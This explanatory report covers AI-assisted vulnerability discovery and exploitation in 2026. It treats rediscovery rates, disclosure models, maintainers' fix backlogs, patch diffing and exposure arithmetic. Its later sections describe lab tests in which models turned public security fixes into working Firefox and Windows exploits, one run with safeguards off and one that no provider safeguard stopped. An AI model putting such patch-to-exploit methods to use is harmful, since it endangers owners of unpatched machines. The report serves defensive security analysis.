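Evidence of AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google and Mandiant found an AI framework (a set of tools built around a model) that exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had fixes.

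Government agencies then issued their own warnings. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

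Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or under 7 a day. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI. However, the increase doesn't show how many attackers exploited a software flaw, because unauthorised access can also result from a stolen password.

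The British assessment and the Google case suggest that AI is making it easier to attack known weaknesses. If so, attacks could rise sharply without any increase in the number of vulnerabilities, and owners could prevent many of the attacks by installing existing fixes. None of these autumn reports shows that attackers relied mainly on flaws that AI had newly discovered.

### What the counts leave out

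Evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public. For Recorded Future's 215 vulnerabilities, the delay averaged 564 days, although half of the delays were 31 days or less. The 16,949 CVE records published in October 2026 had been public for only five to nine weeks by early December. Attackers will almost certainly use more of those flaws, so any comparison with 2025 that includes them understates exploitation.

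Some attacks are never recorded, and others are recorded years late. In a report on zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its numbers may change as people discover past incidents and may not reflect all zero-day exploitation. Better monitoring can also make attacks appear to rise when they haven't. For example, VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew after 2024 partly because WordPress security firms began to assign many more CVE numbers.

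KEV catalogues also count flaws, not victims or losses. A flaw gets one entry whether a spy agency uses it once against one ministry or criminals use it against 50,000 websites. VulnCheck's decoys recorded 1,053 attacks on OpenEMR in November, but these added at most eight entries to VulnCheck's catalogue and none to CISA's. If AI allowed criminals to attack ten times as many organisations through the same flaws, the number of exploited vulnerabilities might not change. The Japanese breach reports come closer to measuring victims, but they cover one country for 16 days and don't include the cost of the breaches.

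Investigators also seldom know which tools an attacker used. Rapid7 found that attackers used AI in 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked between July and September (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). That figure could be too low, because victims may be unable to tell an exploit written by a model from one written by a person. It also doesn't measure how many attacks happened because of AI, since some of them would have happened without it.

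## Does finding bugs leave fewer for attackers?

Finding a flaw leaves one fewer for attackers if the flaw is then fixed. But the fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. The benefit therefore depends on how many flaws remain and how often two parties independently find the same one (rediscovery).

### What 500 fixes are worth

Suppose developers fix 500 flaws in a program where an attacker would otherwise have found ten. If all the flaws are equally easy to find, the value of the fixes depends on how many flaws the program had at the start.

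| Flaws at the start | Flaws left | Share removed | Average number of the attacker's ten flaws already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 99,500 | 0.5% | 0.05 |

If there are 1,000 flaws, the fixes roughly double the work of finding one that remains, but if there are 100,000, they hardly increase it. Even with 1,000 flaws, the chance that the fixes cover all ten of the attacker's flaws is about 1 in 1,000, and the attacker may need only one usable flaw.

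Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Vulnerabilities may be sparse or plentiful, terms that Lbath and colleagues borrow from the security researcher Bruce Schneier. People were debating which is true long before AI systems could find vulnerabilities.

### Rescorla's case against looking

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix before many owners have installed the fix. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether finding flaws prevents enough harm to make up for this. Rescorla (2004) wrote on a mailing list that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, “there's no reason to believe it will result in any intrusions”.

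Rescorla's model compares two costs. The public cost is the damage from attacks after disclosure, and the private cost is the damage from secret attacks before it. A researcher who discloses a flaw causes the public cost for certain. One who keeps quiet causes no cost unless an attacker finds the flaw too, in which case the victims suffer the private cost and, once the secret gets out, the public cost as well. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected damage only when:

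```
p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost
```

If public attacks would cost $100,000 and secret ones $25,000, p has to be above 80 per cent. If secret attacks would cost $900,000 instead, p only has to be above 10 per cent. The threshold also depends on how quickly owners install fixes. If automatic updates cut the cost of public attacks in the first case to $10,000, the threshold falls from 80 to 29 per cent.

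Rescorla expected attacks on secret flaws to do fairly little harm, because an attacker who used one widely would soon hit a closely watched system. He cited an estimate that such flaws stay secret for about a month. The later research mentioned in the first section found that attacks on unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, which suggests that this estimate was too optimistic.

He had no direct measurements of p, so he inferred it from the rate at which people found flaws. If a program has a limited stock of flaws and people keep removing them, new finds should become rarer. If finds don't become rarer, the stock must be so large that an attacker is unlikely to come across any particular flaw. Rescorla found no convincing decline in the rate for three of the four operating systems he examined. The fourth, a version of Red Hat Linux, showed a decline, but other factors could have explained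 it.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, criticised the data Rescorla used. The database left out some known flaws, and its discovery dates could be wrong by several months. It also often omitted older versions that contained a flaw, although that error should have made a decline in finds easier to detect. The most serious gap was that nobody knew how many people had been searching. A steady number of finds could mean that the stock of undiscovered flaws was huge, or that it was shrinking while more people searched each year.

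### The decline in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's conclusion on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced each vulnerability through the project's complete record of code changes to find out when it entered the program. They counted only those already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998, so that flaws in newer code couldn't hide a decline.

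People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half. A statistical model estimated that the 87 found were 67.6 per cent of the total, which would leave about 42. But the decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old vulnerabilities.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure search effort either, so the decline may have happened because people spent less time looking in later years. They also counted some groups of related flaws as one, which they say may have exaggerated the decline. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably.

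Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data, with both datasets ending in 2020. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with age, though their developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

AI systems have since found many more flaws in both programs. The OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was 27 years old, so people had missed it during most of the original study and for two decades afterwards. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs in a single Firefox release that year. These finds are consistent with the earlier declines in reports, because a decline shows only that people are running out of flaws they can find with their current methods. A better method can find flaws that those methods missed.

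### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

Rescorla's critics also questioned the assumption that people find flaws in random order. When Rescorla (2004) defended his argument on the mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla agreed that this was an open question.

Suppose two people each find 10 flaws in a program that has 1,000. If they search at random, they will have an average of 0.1 flaws in common. If both search only among the same 100 easy ones, the average rises to one. Rediscovery can therefore be frequent even when a program has many flaws.

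Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different parties find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, obtained data on 207 flaws and their exploits from a private group that kept them secret. They checked how many of these flaws became public because someone else discovered them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used 2,679 reports to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many flaws at least two parties had reported.

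| Study | Flaws | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 from a private stock, 2002 to 2016 | 0.87% within 90 days, 5.7% within a year, 40% within 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all programs | 2,679 reported flaws, 2009 to 2017 | 12.7% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

The United States has a process for deciding whether its agencies should disclose the flaws they find or keep them for spying, and the RAND figures, which CyberScoop reported by time interval, are relevant to those decisions. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Rescorla's formula gives a similar result. Even with RAND's rediscovery rate of 40 per cent over 14 years, disclosure is worthwhile only if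 secret attacks do more than 1.5 times as much damage as public ones.

However, RAND compared the flaws known to one private group with those known to the public, not with those known to hostile governments or criminals. Herr and colleagues add that nobody else can check RAND's data, and that only 61 per cent of the flaws in it had accurate dates.

The figures from Herr and colleagues have errors in both directions. The study undercounts rediscoveries because it could count them only between the first report and the public fix, after which hardly anyone has a reason to report the flaw again. It also missed some within that period. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one, so the study didn't count the rediscovery. But some of the rediscoveries it did count may not have been independent, since news of one flaw can lead other researchers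 to search the same code. An earlier version of the study also counted duplicates generated by Google's own fuzzing system. Removing such errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a group that sells exploits keeps the flaws that suit its customers, while reports to software makers cover a much wider range. Most AI-found flaws are also reported to software makers, so the higher rates are probably the better guide for AI-found flaws.

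A low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are plentiful, or just that they are hard to find. If they are plentiful, AI should make little difference to the rate unless it leads everyone to the same flaws. If they are hard to find, AI could raise the rate a lot.

### If everyone uses similar AI tools

The rediscovery rate gives a rough estimate of how many later finds a batch of fixes prevents:

```
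100 flaws fixed × 5.7% rediscovered in a year = about 6
100 flaws fixed × 50%  rediscovered in a year = 50
```

The 5.7 per cent is RAND's figure, from before AI systems could find flaws in real software. The 50 per cent is an assumption about what might happen if attackers and defenders ran similar models on the same code, and nobody has measured it. Both results are upper limits on how many attackers' finds were prevented in that year, because some of the people who rediscover a flaw would report it.

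Similar models may well find similar flaws. In one test, almost all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits used the same two bugs. But that was one model working from a fixed list of crashes, and agents' results on other tests vary from run to run. Two companies that give the same model different instructions, or different parts of a program to search, might find largely different flaws.

A higher rediscovery rate makes fixes more valuable, but it also makes slow fixes more dangerous. Researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Lbath and colleagues note that this presumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. At RAND's rate, other people would find about one flaw in 100 during those 90 days. If the yearly rate were 50 per cent, spread evenly over the year, they would find about 12 in 100.

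In a case from October 2026, three parties reported within six weeks the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. One case doesn't show how often different parties find the same flaw, and the attackers may have learned of this one without finding it themselves.

The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as public. This makes sense if anyone with access to a similar model could find the same bug, because secrecy would then delay the fix without keeping the bug from attackers. The case for this rule is weaker when the finder used a model that few others have or spent weeks directing it.

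### Are the old flaws running out?

If AI systems were exhausting the stock of bugs, old ones should eventually become harder to find. So far, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old have risen 6- to 11-fold. Most of this increase matched the overall growth in CVE records, but old bugs' share of the records that could be dated also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date.

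The rise is weaker evidence that many flaws remain than it might seem, because search effort has also grown. In the invented example below, a program starts with 10,000 flaws. People find 1 per cent of them in the first month, and the share of remaining flaws they find doubles each month after that as their tools improve.

| Month | Share of remaining flaws found | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
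| 1 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 2% | 198 | 9,702 |
| 3 | 4% | 388 | 9,314 |
| 4 | 8% | 745 | 8,569 |
| 5 | 16% | 1,371 | 7,198 |
| 6 | 32% | 2,303 | 4,895 |

By the sixth month, the number of flaws found has risen 23-fold and is still climbing, even though more than half of the flaws are gone. Someone who looked only at the number of reports could not tell that fewer flaws remained. A better test would be to run the same model on the same code every few months, with the same budget, and see whether it finds less after each round of fixes, though this would measure only the flaws that this model can find.

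### Will the surge end?

Some practitioners expect the surge in reports to end once AI systems have searched the existing code. The strongest evidence for this is that much old code hardly changes, so a correct fix can last for decades. In Ozment and Schechter's study, at least 61 per cent of OpenBSD's lines were unchanged after 7.5 years, and 62 per cent of the vulnerabilities found had been there at the start of that period. A large share of today's reports could likewise be about old bugs that owners need to fix only once.

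Owners can also run the same tools on new code before they release it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) imagines AI tools that find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software. Any vulnerabilities left could then all be hard to find, and attackers would need much more computing time to find each one.

The opposing view is that fixing bugs one at a time never gets the number close to zero. Lbath and colleagues cite two essays from 2026 for it, *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* by the software engineer Alex Gaynor, and *Approaching zero bugs?* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer. (“Vulnpocalypse” is a nickname for the surge.)

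There is also good evidence that finding bugs may not leave fewer for attackers. Each new generation of models has found flaws that earlier methods missed, so a sweep by today's models may have to be repeated with next year's. Some fixes don't fully remove the vulnerability, including about 7 per cent of the 4,080 security fixes in one study that Lbath and colleagues cite. Developers also keep adding code, which introduces new flaws.

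### New code adds new flaws

The effect of new code depends on how fast it adds flaws compared with how fast people remove them. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, its developers fix half of the stock every year, and new code then adds 200:

```
year 1:  1,000 ÷ 2 + 200 = 700
year 2:    700 ÷ 2 + 200 = 550
year 3:    550 ÷ 2 + 200 = 475
```

The stock keeps shrinking until it levels off at 400. If AI tools lead the developers to write three times as much code of the same quality, new code adds 600 flaws a year and the stock grows to 1,200, more than at the start. If they also remove two thirds of the new flaws before release, the stock levels off at 400 again.

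The number of flaws doesn't depend only on the amount of code. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between the number of lines an OpenBSD release added or changed and the number of vulnerabilities people later reported in those lines, though they had only eight releases to compare. The highest rate was 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, in a release that introduced OpenSSL and other security software. That code may have been worse or may just have attracted more attention.

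AI-written code could increase or reduce the stock of vulnerabilities. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that programs people create on demand with AI were generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models wrote insecure code and many of their users knew little about security. He expected the models to improve, but didn't know by how much. Many of these programs are hard to attack from outside, however, because users may delete them after an afternoon and strangers usually can't get a copy to study. The danger is greater if a program stays in use for years or its author adds it to a shared library, where attackers can read it and many other programs may depend on it.

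### Removing whole classes of flaw

If developers can't fix flaws faster than they find and create them, they can try to make some kinds of flaw impossible. The best example is Android, where Google has written much of the new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. According to Lbath and colleagues, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. The very low rate of such flaws in Android's Rust code, described earlier, supports the view that the change of language caused the drop, although a share can also fall because other flaws become more common.

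This approach can prevent flaws that nobody has found yet, so its value doesn't depend on rediscovery. If a language rules out overflows like the thumbnail program's, it doesn't matter how many similar mistakes the programmers would have made or how good the attackers' models are. But it doesn't prevent other classes of flaws, such as missing permission checks.

It is also much harder to apply to the old code where many severe flaws are now turning up. Language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust, whereas OpenBSD had more than 10 million lines in 1998. Another option is to delete code that attackers can reach but users don't need. One company used a language model on OpenSSH, a remote-login program, to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach before logging in. Mathematical proofs can also rule out crashes. One company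 reported such proofs for 239 functions in 123 libraries, but they hold only for inputs up to a certain size.

For most existing software, fixing flaws one at a time therefore remains necessary, even if Gaynor and Stenberg are right that it will never remove them all. It helps most when the software has few flaws or when attackers are likely to find the same ones. It doesn't help devices that can't receive updates, and Schneier points out that many internet-connected appliances and industrial machines run old software with no security team to maintain it.

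## How long do users stay exposed after a flaw is found?

Users often stay exposed for months after someone finds a flaw, because maintainers have to write and release a fix, and then the owner of each affected system has to install it. AI can speed up some of this work, but it can also help attackers use a published fix to create an exploit before owners have installed the fix.

### Who can attack at each stage

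Suppose a researcher finds the missing length check in the thumbnail program and reports it privately to the maintainers.

| Stage | Who could attack | What owners can do |
|---|---|---|
| Found but not reported | The finder, and anyone who finds the flaw independently | Rely on other defences |
| Reported, with no fix yet | The same people, and anyone who gets hold of the report | Rely on other defences |
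| Fix visible in the source code but not released | Anyone who spots the fix among the code changes | Wait for the release |
| Fixed version released | Anyone who compares it with the old version | Install it |
| Fix installed | Nobody, if the fix is complete | Check whether an attacker got in earlier |

The number of possible attackers rises sharply once a fix is public, but machines stay vulnerable at least until their owners can install it. In many open-source projects, there is a gap between the fix becoming public and becoming installable, because developers change the code in public and release a new version later. Closed software usually has no such gap, because customers and attackers get the fixed program at the same time.

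### Why a fix can help attackers

The fix for the thumbnail program is one new line, marked here with a plus sign:

```
  n      = header.data_length
+ if n > 4096: reject(file)
  buffer = allocate(4096)
  copy(file, buffer, n)
```

Anyone who reads the new line learns that the old version accepted lengths above 4,096. Without the fix, an attacker would have had to search the whole program for the mistake. Comparing versions this way is called patch diffing. It also works on compiled programs, as AI agents showed in the CyberBinGym tests. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements when it first publishes them, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but the changed code still shows what was wrong.

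Patch diffing used to be slow, specialised work, which gave owners time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

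Maintainers can reduce users' exposure by shortening the time between making a fix public and delivering it. Withholding the fix would still leave users exposed to anyone who already knew about the flaw.

### How long do maintainers take?

The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to software makers, who get 120 days to fix each flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its advisories. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. In the most recent quarter it was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 flaws.

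These medians include only flaws that the makers fixed, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed reports. They still suggest that established companies have mostly kept pace with the increase in reports so far. Chrome's developers have become a little faster. Their median for reports from outsiders fell from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was between 16 and 26 days.

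However, many reports never lead to a fix. The table below uses figures Lbath and colleagues collected from several bug-finding programmes, some of which didn't use language models.

| Programme | How reports reach the maintainers | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected by researchers | 376 | 93% |
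| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, a Linux kernel fuzzer | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, run by the firm Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW's AI agent | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

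Maintainers fixed 58 to 94 per cent of the selected reports but only 5 to 26 per cent of those sent in bulk. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. XBOW's total, for instance, includes reports that recipients rejected as invalid. Low repair rates for bulk reports also predate AI bug-finding, as the syzbot figure shows.

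KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says it checked and reported 120 findings in 15 projects and that 80 per cent of them now have fixes. This fits the pattern for selected reports. KIberblick attributes the fix rate to careful checking before each report, which also limits how many reports it can send.

### 629 fixes or 217?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues count 629 of these findings as fixed, or 12 per cent. A week later, VulnCheck put the number of fixed findings at 217, a figure that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reported.

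Both numbers come from Anthropic. The 629 on its dashboard are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in its public ledger, a separate list that it updates in occasional batches. KIberblick treats the 217 as part of the 629.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the other 412 lack the "fixed" label, but the ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. In early September, Garrity found 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November, the dashboard count had risen by 208 and the ledger count by only 15. VulnCheck's statement that Anthropic recorded "just 15 additional fixes" in two months is correct for the ledger but far too low as an estimate of how many fixes maintainers made. The dashboard's total of 629 is the better figure, although it doesn't show how many users have installed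 the fixes.

VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates, which gives a fix rate of 0.6 per cent. Maintainers had not yet received most of those candidates, so they couldn't have fixed them.

Many maintainers still had time left, which may also help explain the low numbers. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: most reports were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, some fixes had appeared without a public advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason still applied to many reports in November. In early September, the ledger listed about 2,300 reports as sent, so if it was complete, more than half of the 5,087 reports were no more than about two months old.

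Unfinished disclosure periods explain only part of the shortfall. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by early June. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, nearly 1,000 of the reports would have had no known fix five months later. Some may have been duplicates or false alarms, but many probably described real flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

### When owners scan their own code

Companies that search their own software have fixed far more flaws. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Lbath and colleagues found three companies that shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code than they had before.

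Anthropic's own work shows the same contrast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's statement that more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems now have fixes. "Security issues" may be a broader category than vulnerabilities, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 629. Anthropic also reported in May that customers had used its Claude Security tool to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

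The staff of the company that owns a program know what it should do and which parts outsiders can reach, and their employer pays them to fix its flaws. They don't need to persuade anyone outside the company that a bug report is worth reading. But the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain, and customers still have to install the updates.

### Is repair now the limit?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, argue that finding flaws is no longer the main constraint on defenders. AI has made it cheap to produce reports, but people still have to check them, decide which matter, review the fixes and release them. Their model adds up five costs:

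```
total cost = generating candidates
           + checking and removing duplicates
           + showing what an attacker could gain
           + preparing tests and fixes
           + prioritising, reviewing and releasing
```

If AI makes only the first item cheaper, the total cost of each report falls a little, while the growing number of reports drives up the amount of other work. They illustrate this with Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports, which led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities. They assume that running the AI cost between $5,000 and $20,000, and that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needed between half an hour and two hours to check each report:

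```
running the AI:   $5,000–$20,000 ÷ 22 = $227–$909 per vulnerability
checking reports: $5,600–$56,000 ÷ 22 = $255–$2,545 per vulnerability
```

Checking the reports could therefore cost as much as finding the bugs, or more. The inputs are guesses, and dividing by 22 makes the reports look more wasteful than they were, since Mozilla also fixed most of the other 90 bugs. Still, the example shows why repairs would cost money even if the AI were free.

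In open-source projects, volunteers often do this work in evenings and on weekends. Pesoli and colleagues describe how one plausible report can require a maintainer to work through unfamiliar code, find out whether a stranger controls the input, test several versions, check a fix for side effects and coordinate a release. A false report can take almost as long. KIberblick reports that curl's lead maintainer spent hours on the five Mythos Preview findings, only one of which was a vulnerability.

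Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which spares its maintainers the work of handling them in secret but also lets attackers read them. Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, EconoTimes reports. A shorter period may get fixes to users sooner where a company has staff to write them, but a volunteer with a backlog may miss the deadline.

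AI can also write fixes, so the backlog need not grow if repair becomes cheaper as quickly as discovery does. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites research systems that produce plausible fixes for more than 80 per cent of flaws in some tests, and commercial tools whose makers advertise that developers accept 60 to 70 per cent of their fixes. But the paper argues that most of the cost of repair comes from checking what else a change might break, adapting it for older versions, scheduling releases and waiting for customers to upgrade. It acknowledges that nobody has published a cost breakdown that would settle the question.

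Writing a correct fix can also be difficult. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against fixes that block one exploit without removing its cause. If the thumbnail program rejected only pictures with a length of exactly 5,000, it would pass a test with the original proof of vulnerability, but a length of 5,001 would still cause an overflow. People therefore still need to review many AI-written fixes, though maintainers accepted 69 per cent of them in one programme that Lbath and colleagues cite.

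The evidence supports Pesoli and colleagues most clearly for volunteer projects that receive reports in bulk. It is weaker for large companies, which have released many more fixes without clearly taking longer.

### Attacks built from public fixes

Two studies in 2026 tested how quickly AI can turn a security fix into an attack. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published the first in June, and Epoch AI published the second, a test of the open-weight model GLM 5.3, in October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's test.

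| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel | Complete Firefox browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| Starting information | One security fix at a time | Old and new compiled files, and Microsoft's advisory | Everything public on the release date |
| Goal | Run code and read a secret file | Turn an ordinary account into one with full control | Read a visitor's file through a web page |
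| Successes | 8 of 18 flaws | 8 of 21 flaws | 6 of 6 releases |
| Speed | First exploit in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours | First crash in 31 minutes | 12 to 48 hours |
| Computing cost | Not stated | About $2,000 per exploit | About $1,000 per release |

Firefox updates itself, which should help defenders, but the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied had been public for a median of 19 days before release. In a test, Mythos Preview built its first exploit within an hour of receiving a fix that had become public 18 days before users could install it. But the researchers tested the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, and told the model which changes were security fixes.

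The Windows test was harder in one respect, because Mythos Preview had no source code. The model still caused a crash with 18 of the 21 flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Owners who postpone updates because of these ratings may be relying on an estimate of what human attackers can do. All the Windows flaws required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine, so none would have been enough to break in from outside.

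Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse. Opus 4.8, the best of them, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows, even with its safeguards off.

GLM 5.3 had to do more of the work itself. It searched Firefox's public code for fixes that had not reached users, recognised which ones concerned security and chose how to combine the flaws. It then built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The model succeeded against every Firefox version current between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

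GLM 5.3 could choose the most useful flaws in each release, so its six successes don't mean that it could exploit every flaw that was fixed. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The $1,000 covers only a successful attack on one release. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including setting up the tests, and about the same on Chrome, where the attacks failed.

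Both studies measured exploit-building in a laboratory. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The recorded time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably so far. Lbath and colleagues found that public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record compared with 1 to 2 days in earlier years. The laboratory studies show that attacks within hours or days of a fix are possible, but they don't show that such attacks have become common.

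Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but even weekly updates would have left time for the attacks in these tests.

### How quickly do owners install fixes?

Many organisations take weeks or months to install even urgent fixes. *After Cheap Discovery* cites a 2026 report by the telecoms company Verizon, based on more than a billion records of vulnerability detections. Organisations had fully fixed 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Because organisations fixed only about a quarter of these flaws, the 43-day median probably covers only completed fixes, and the typical exposure is longer.

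Attackers were already using these flaws, so owners had an unusually strong reason to act and may well be slower with other flaws. Adding Verizon's 43 days to the Zero Day Initiative's 96 to 119 gives a rough total of 139 to 162 days, or about five months, from report to installation. This total only indicates the scale, because the two medians cover different flaws.

Automatic updates help, but they don't reach every machine at once. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which updates that install silently took 27 days to reach half the machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, is faster. Xiao and colleagues say it typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Some medical devices and industrial machines can accept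 updates only during fixed maintenance periods, or depend on the manufacturer to supply them.

### Counting machine-days of exposure

The effect of these delays can be measured in machine-days. One machine-day is one unpatched machine for one day while a working exploit exists. The example below compares two groups of 1,000 machines with the same flaw under these assumptions:

- The fix is released on day 0, it works, and nobody had an exploit before then.
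- Attackers can reach every unpatched machine, and no other defence stops them.
- With automatic updates, machines install the fix at an even rate and all have it by day 11, when Autopatch forces a restart.
- In the slower group, half the machines have the fix by day 43, in line with Verizon's median, and an even rate means that all have it by day 86.

If D is the number of days until every machine has the fix and T is the day the exploit appears, the exposure is:

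```
machine-days = 1,000 × (D − T)² ÷ (2 × D)
```

The number of unpatched machines falls to zero at a constant rate, so the formula gives the area of a triangle. For automatic updates and an exploit after five days, the area is 1,000 × 6² ÷ 22, or about 1,600 machine-days.

| | Exploit after 5 days | Exploit after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | 1,600 | 5,300 |
| 43-day median | 38,100 | 42,800 |

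Cutting the time to develop an exploit from five days to five hours more than triples the exposure of machines with automatic updates, but increases that of the slower group by only about 12 per cent. Most of the slower group's exposure comes after the first five days, when even the slower exploit would be ready. Machines with automatic updates are still far less exposed to the five-hour exploit than the slower group is to the five-day one.

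The example counts exposure only from the release date, which understates it for open-source software. Suppose the fix is visible in the source code for 19 days before release, as was typical in the Firefox study, and an exploit appears five hours after the fix becomes visible. All 1,000 machines are then exposed for almost 19 days before any can update. With automatic updates, the total rises from 5,300 to about 24,300 machine-days. Cutting the wait before release to seven days would reduce the total to about 12,300.

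Machine-days don't measure attacks or losses, and most exposed machines may never be attacked. The slower group's total is probably too low, since real organisations often have machines that never get the fix. A hundred such machines would add 36,500 machine-days in a year, almost as many as the whole group's total in the table.
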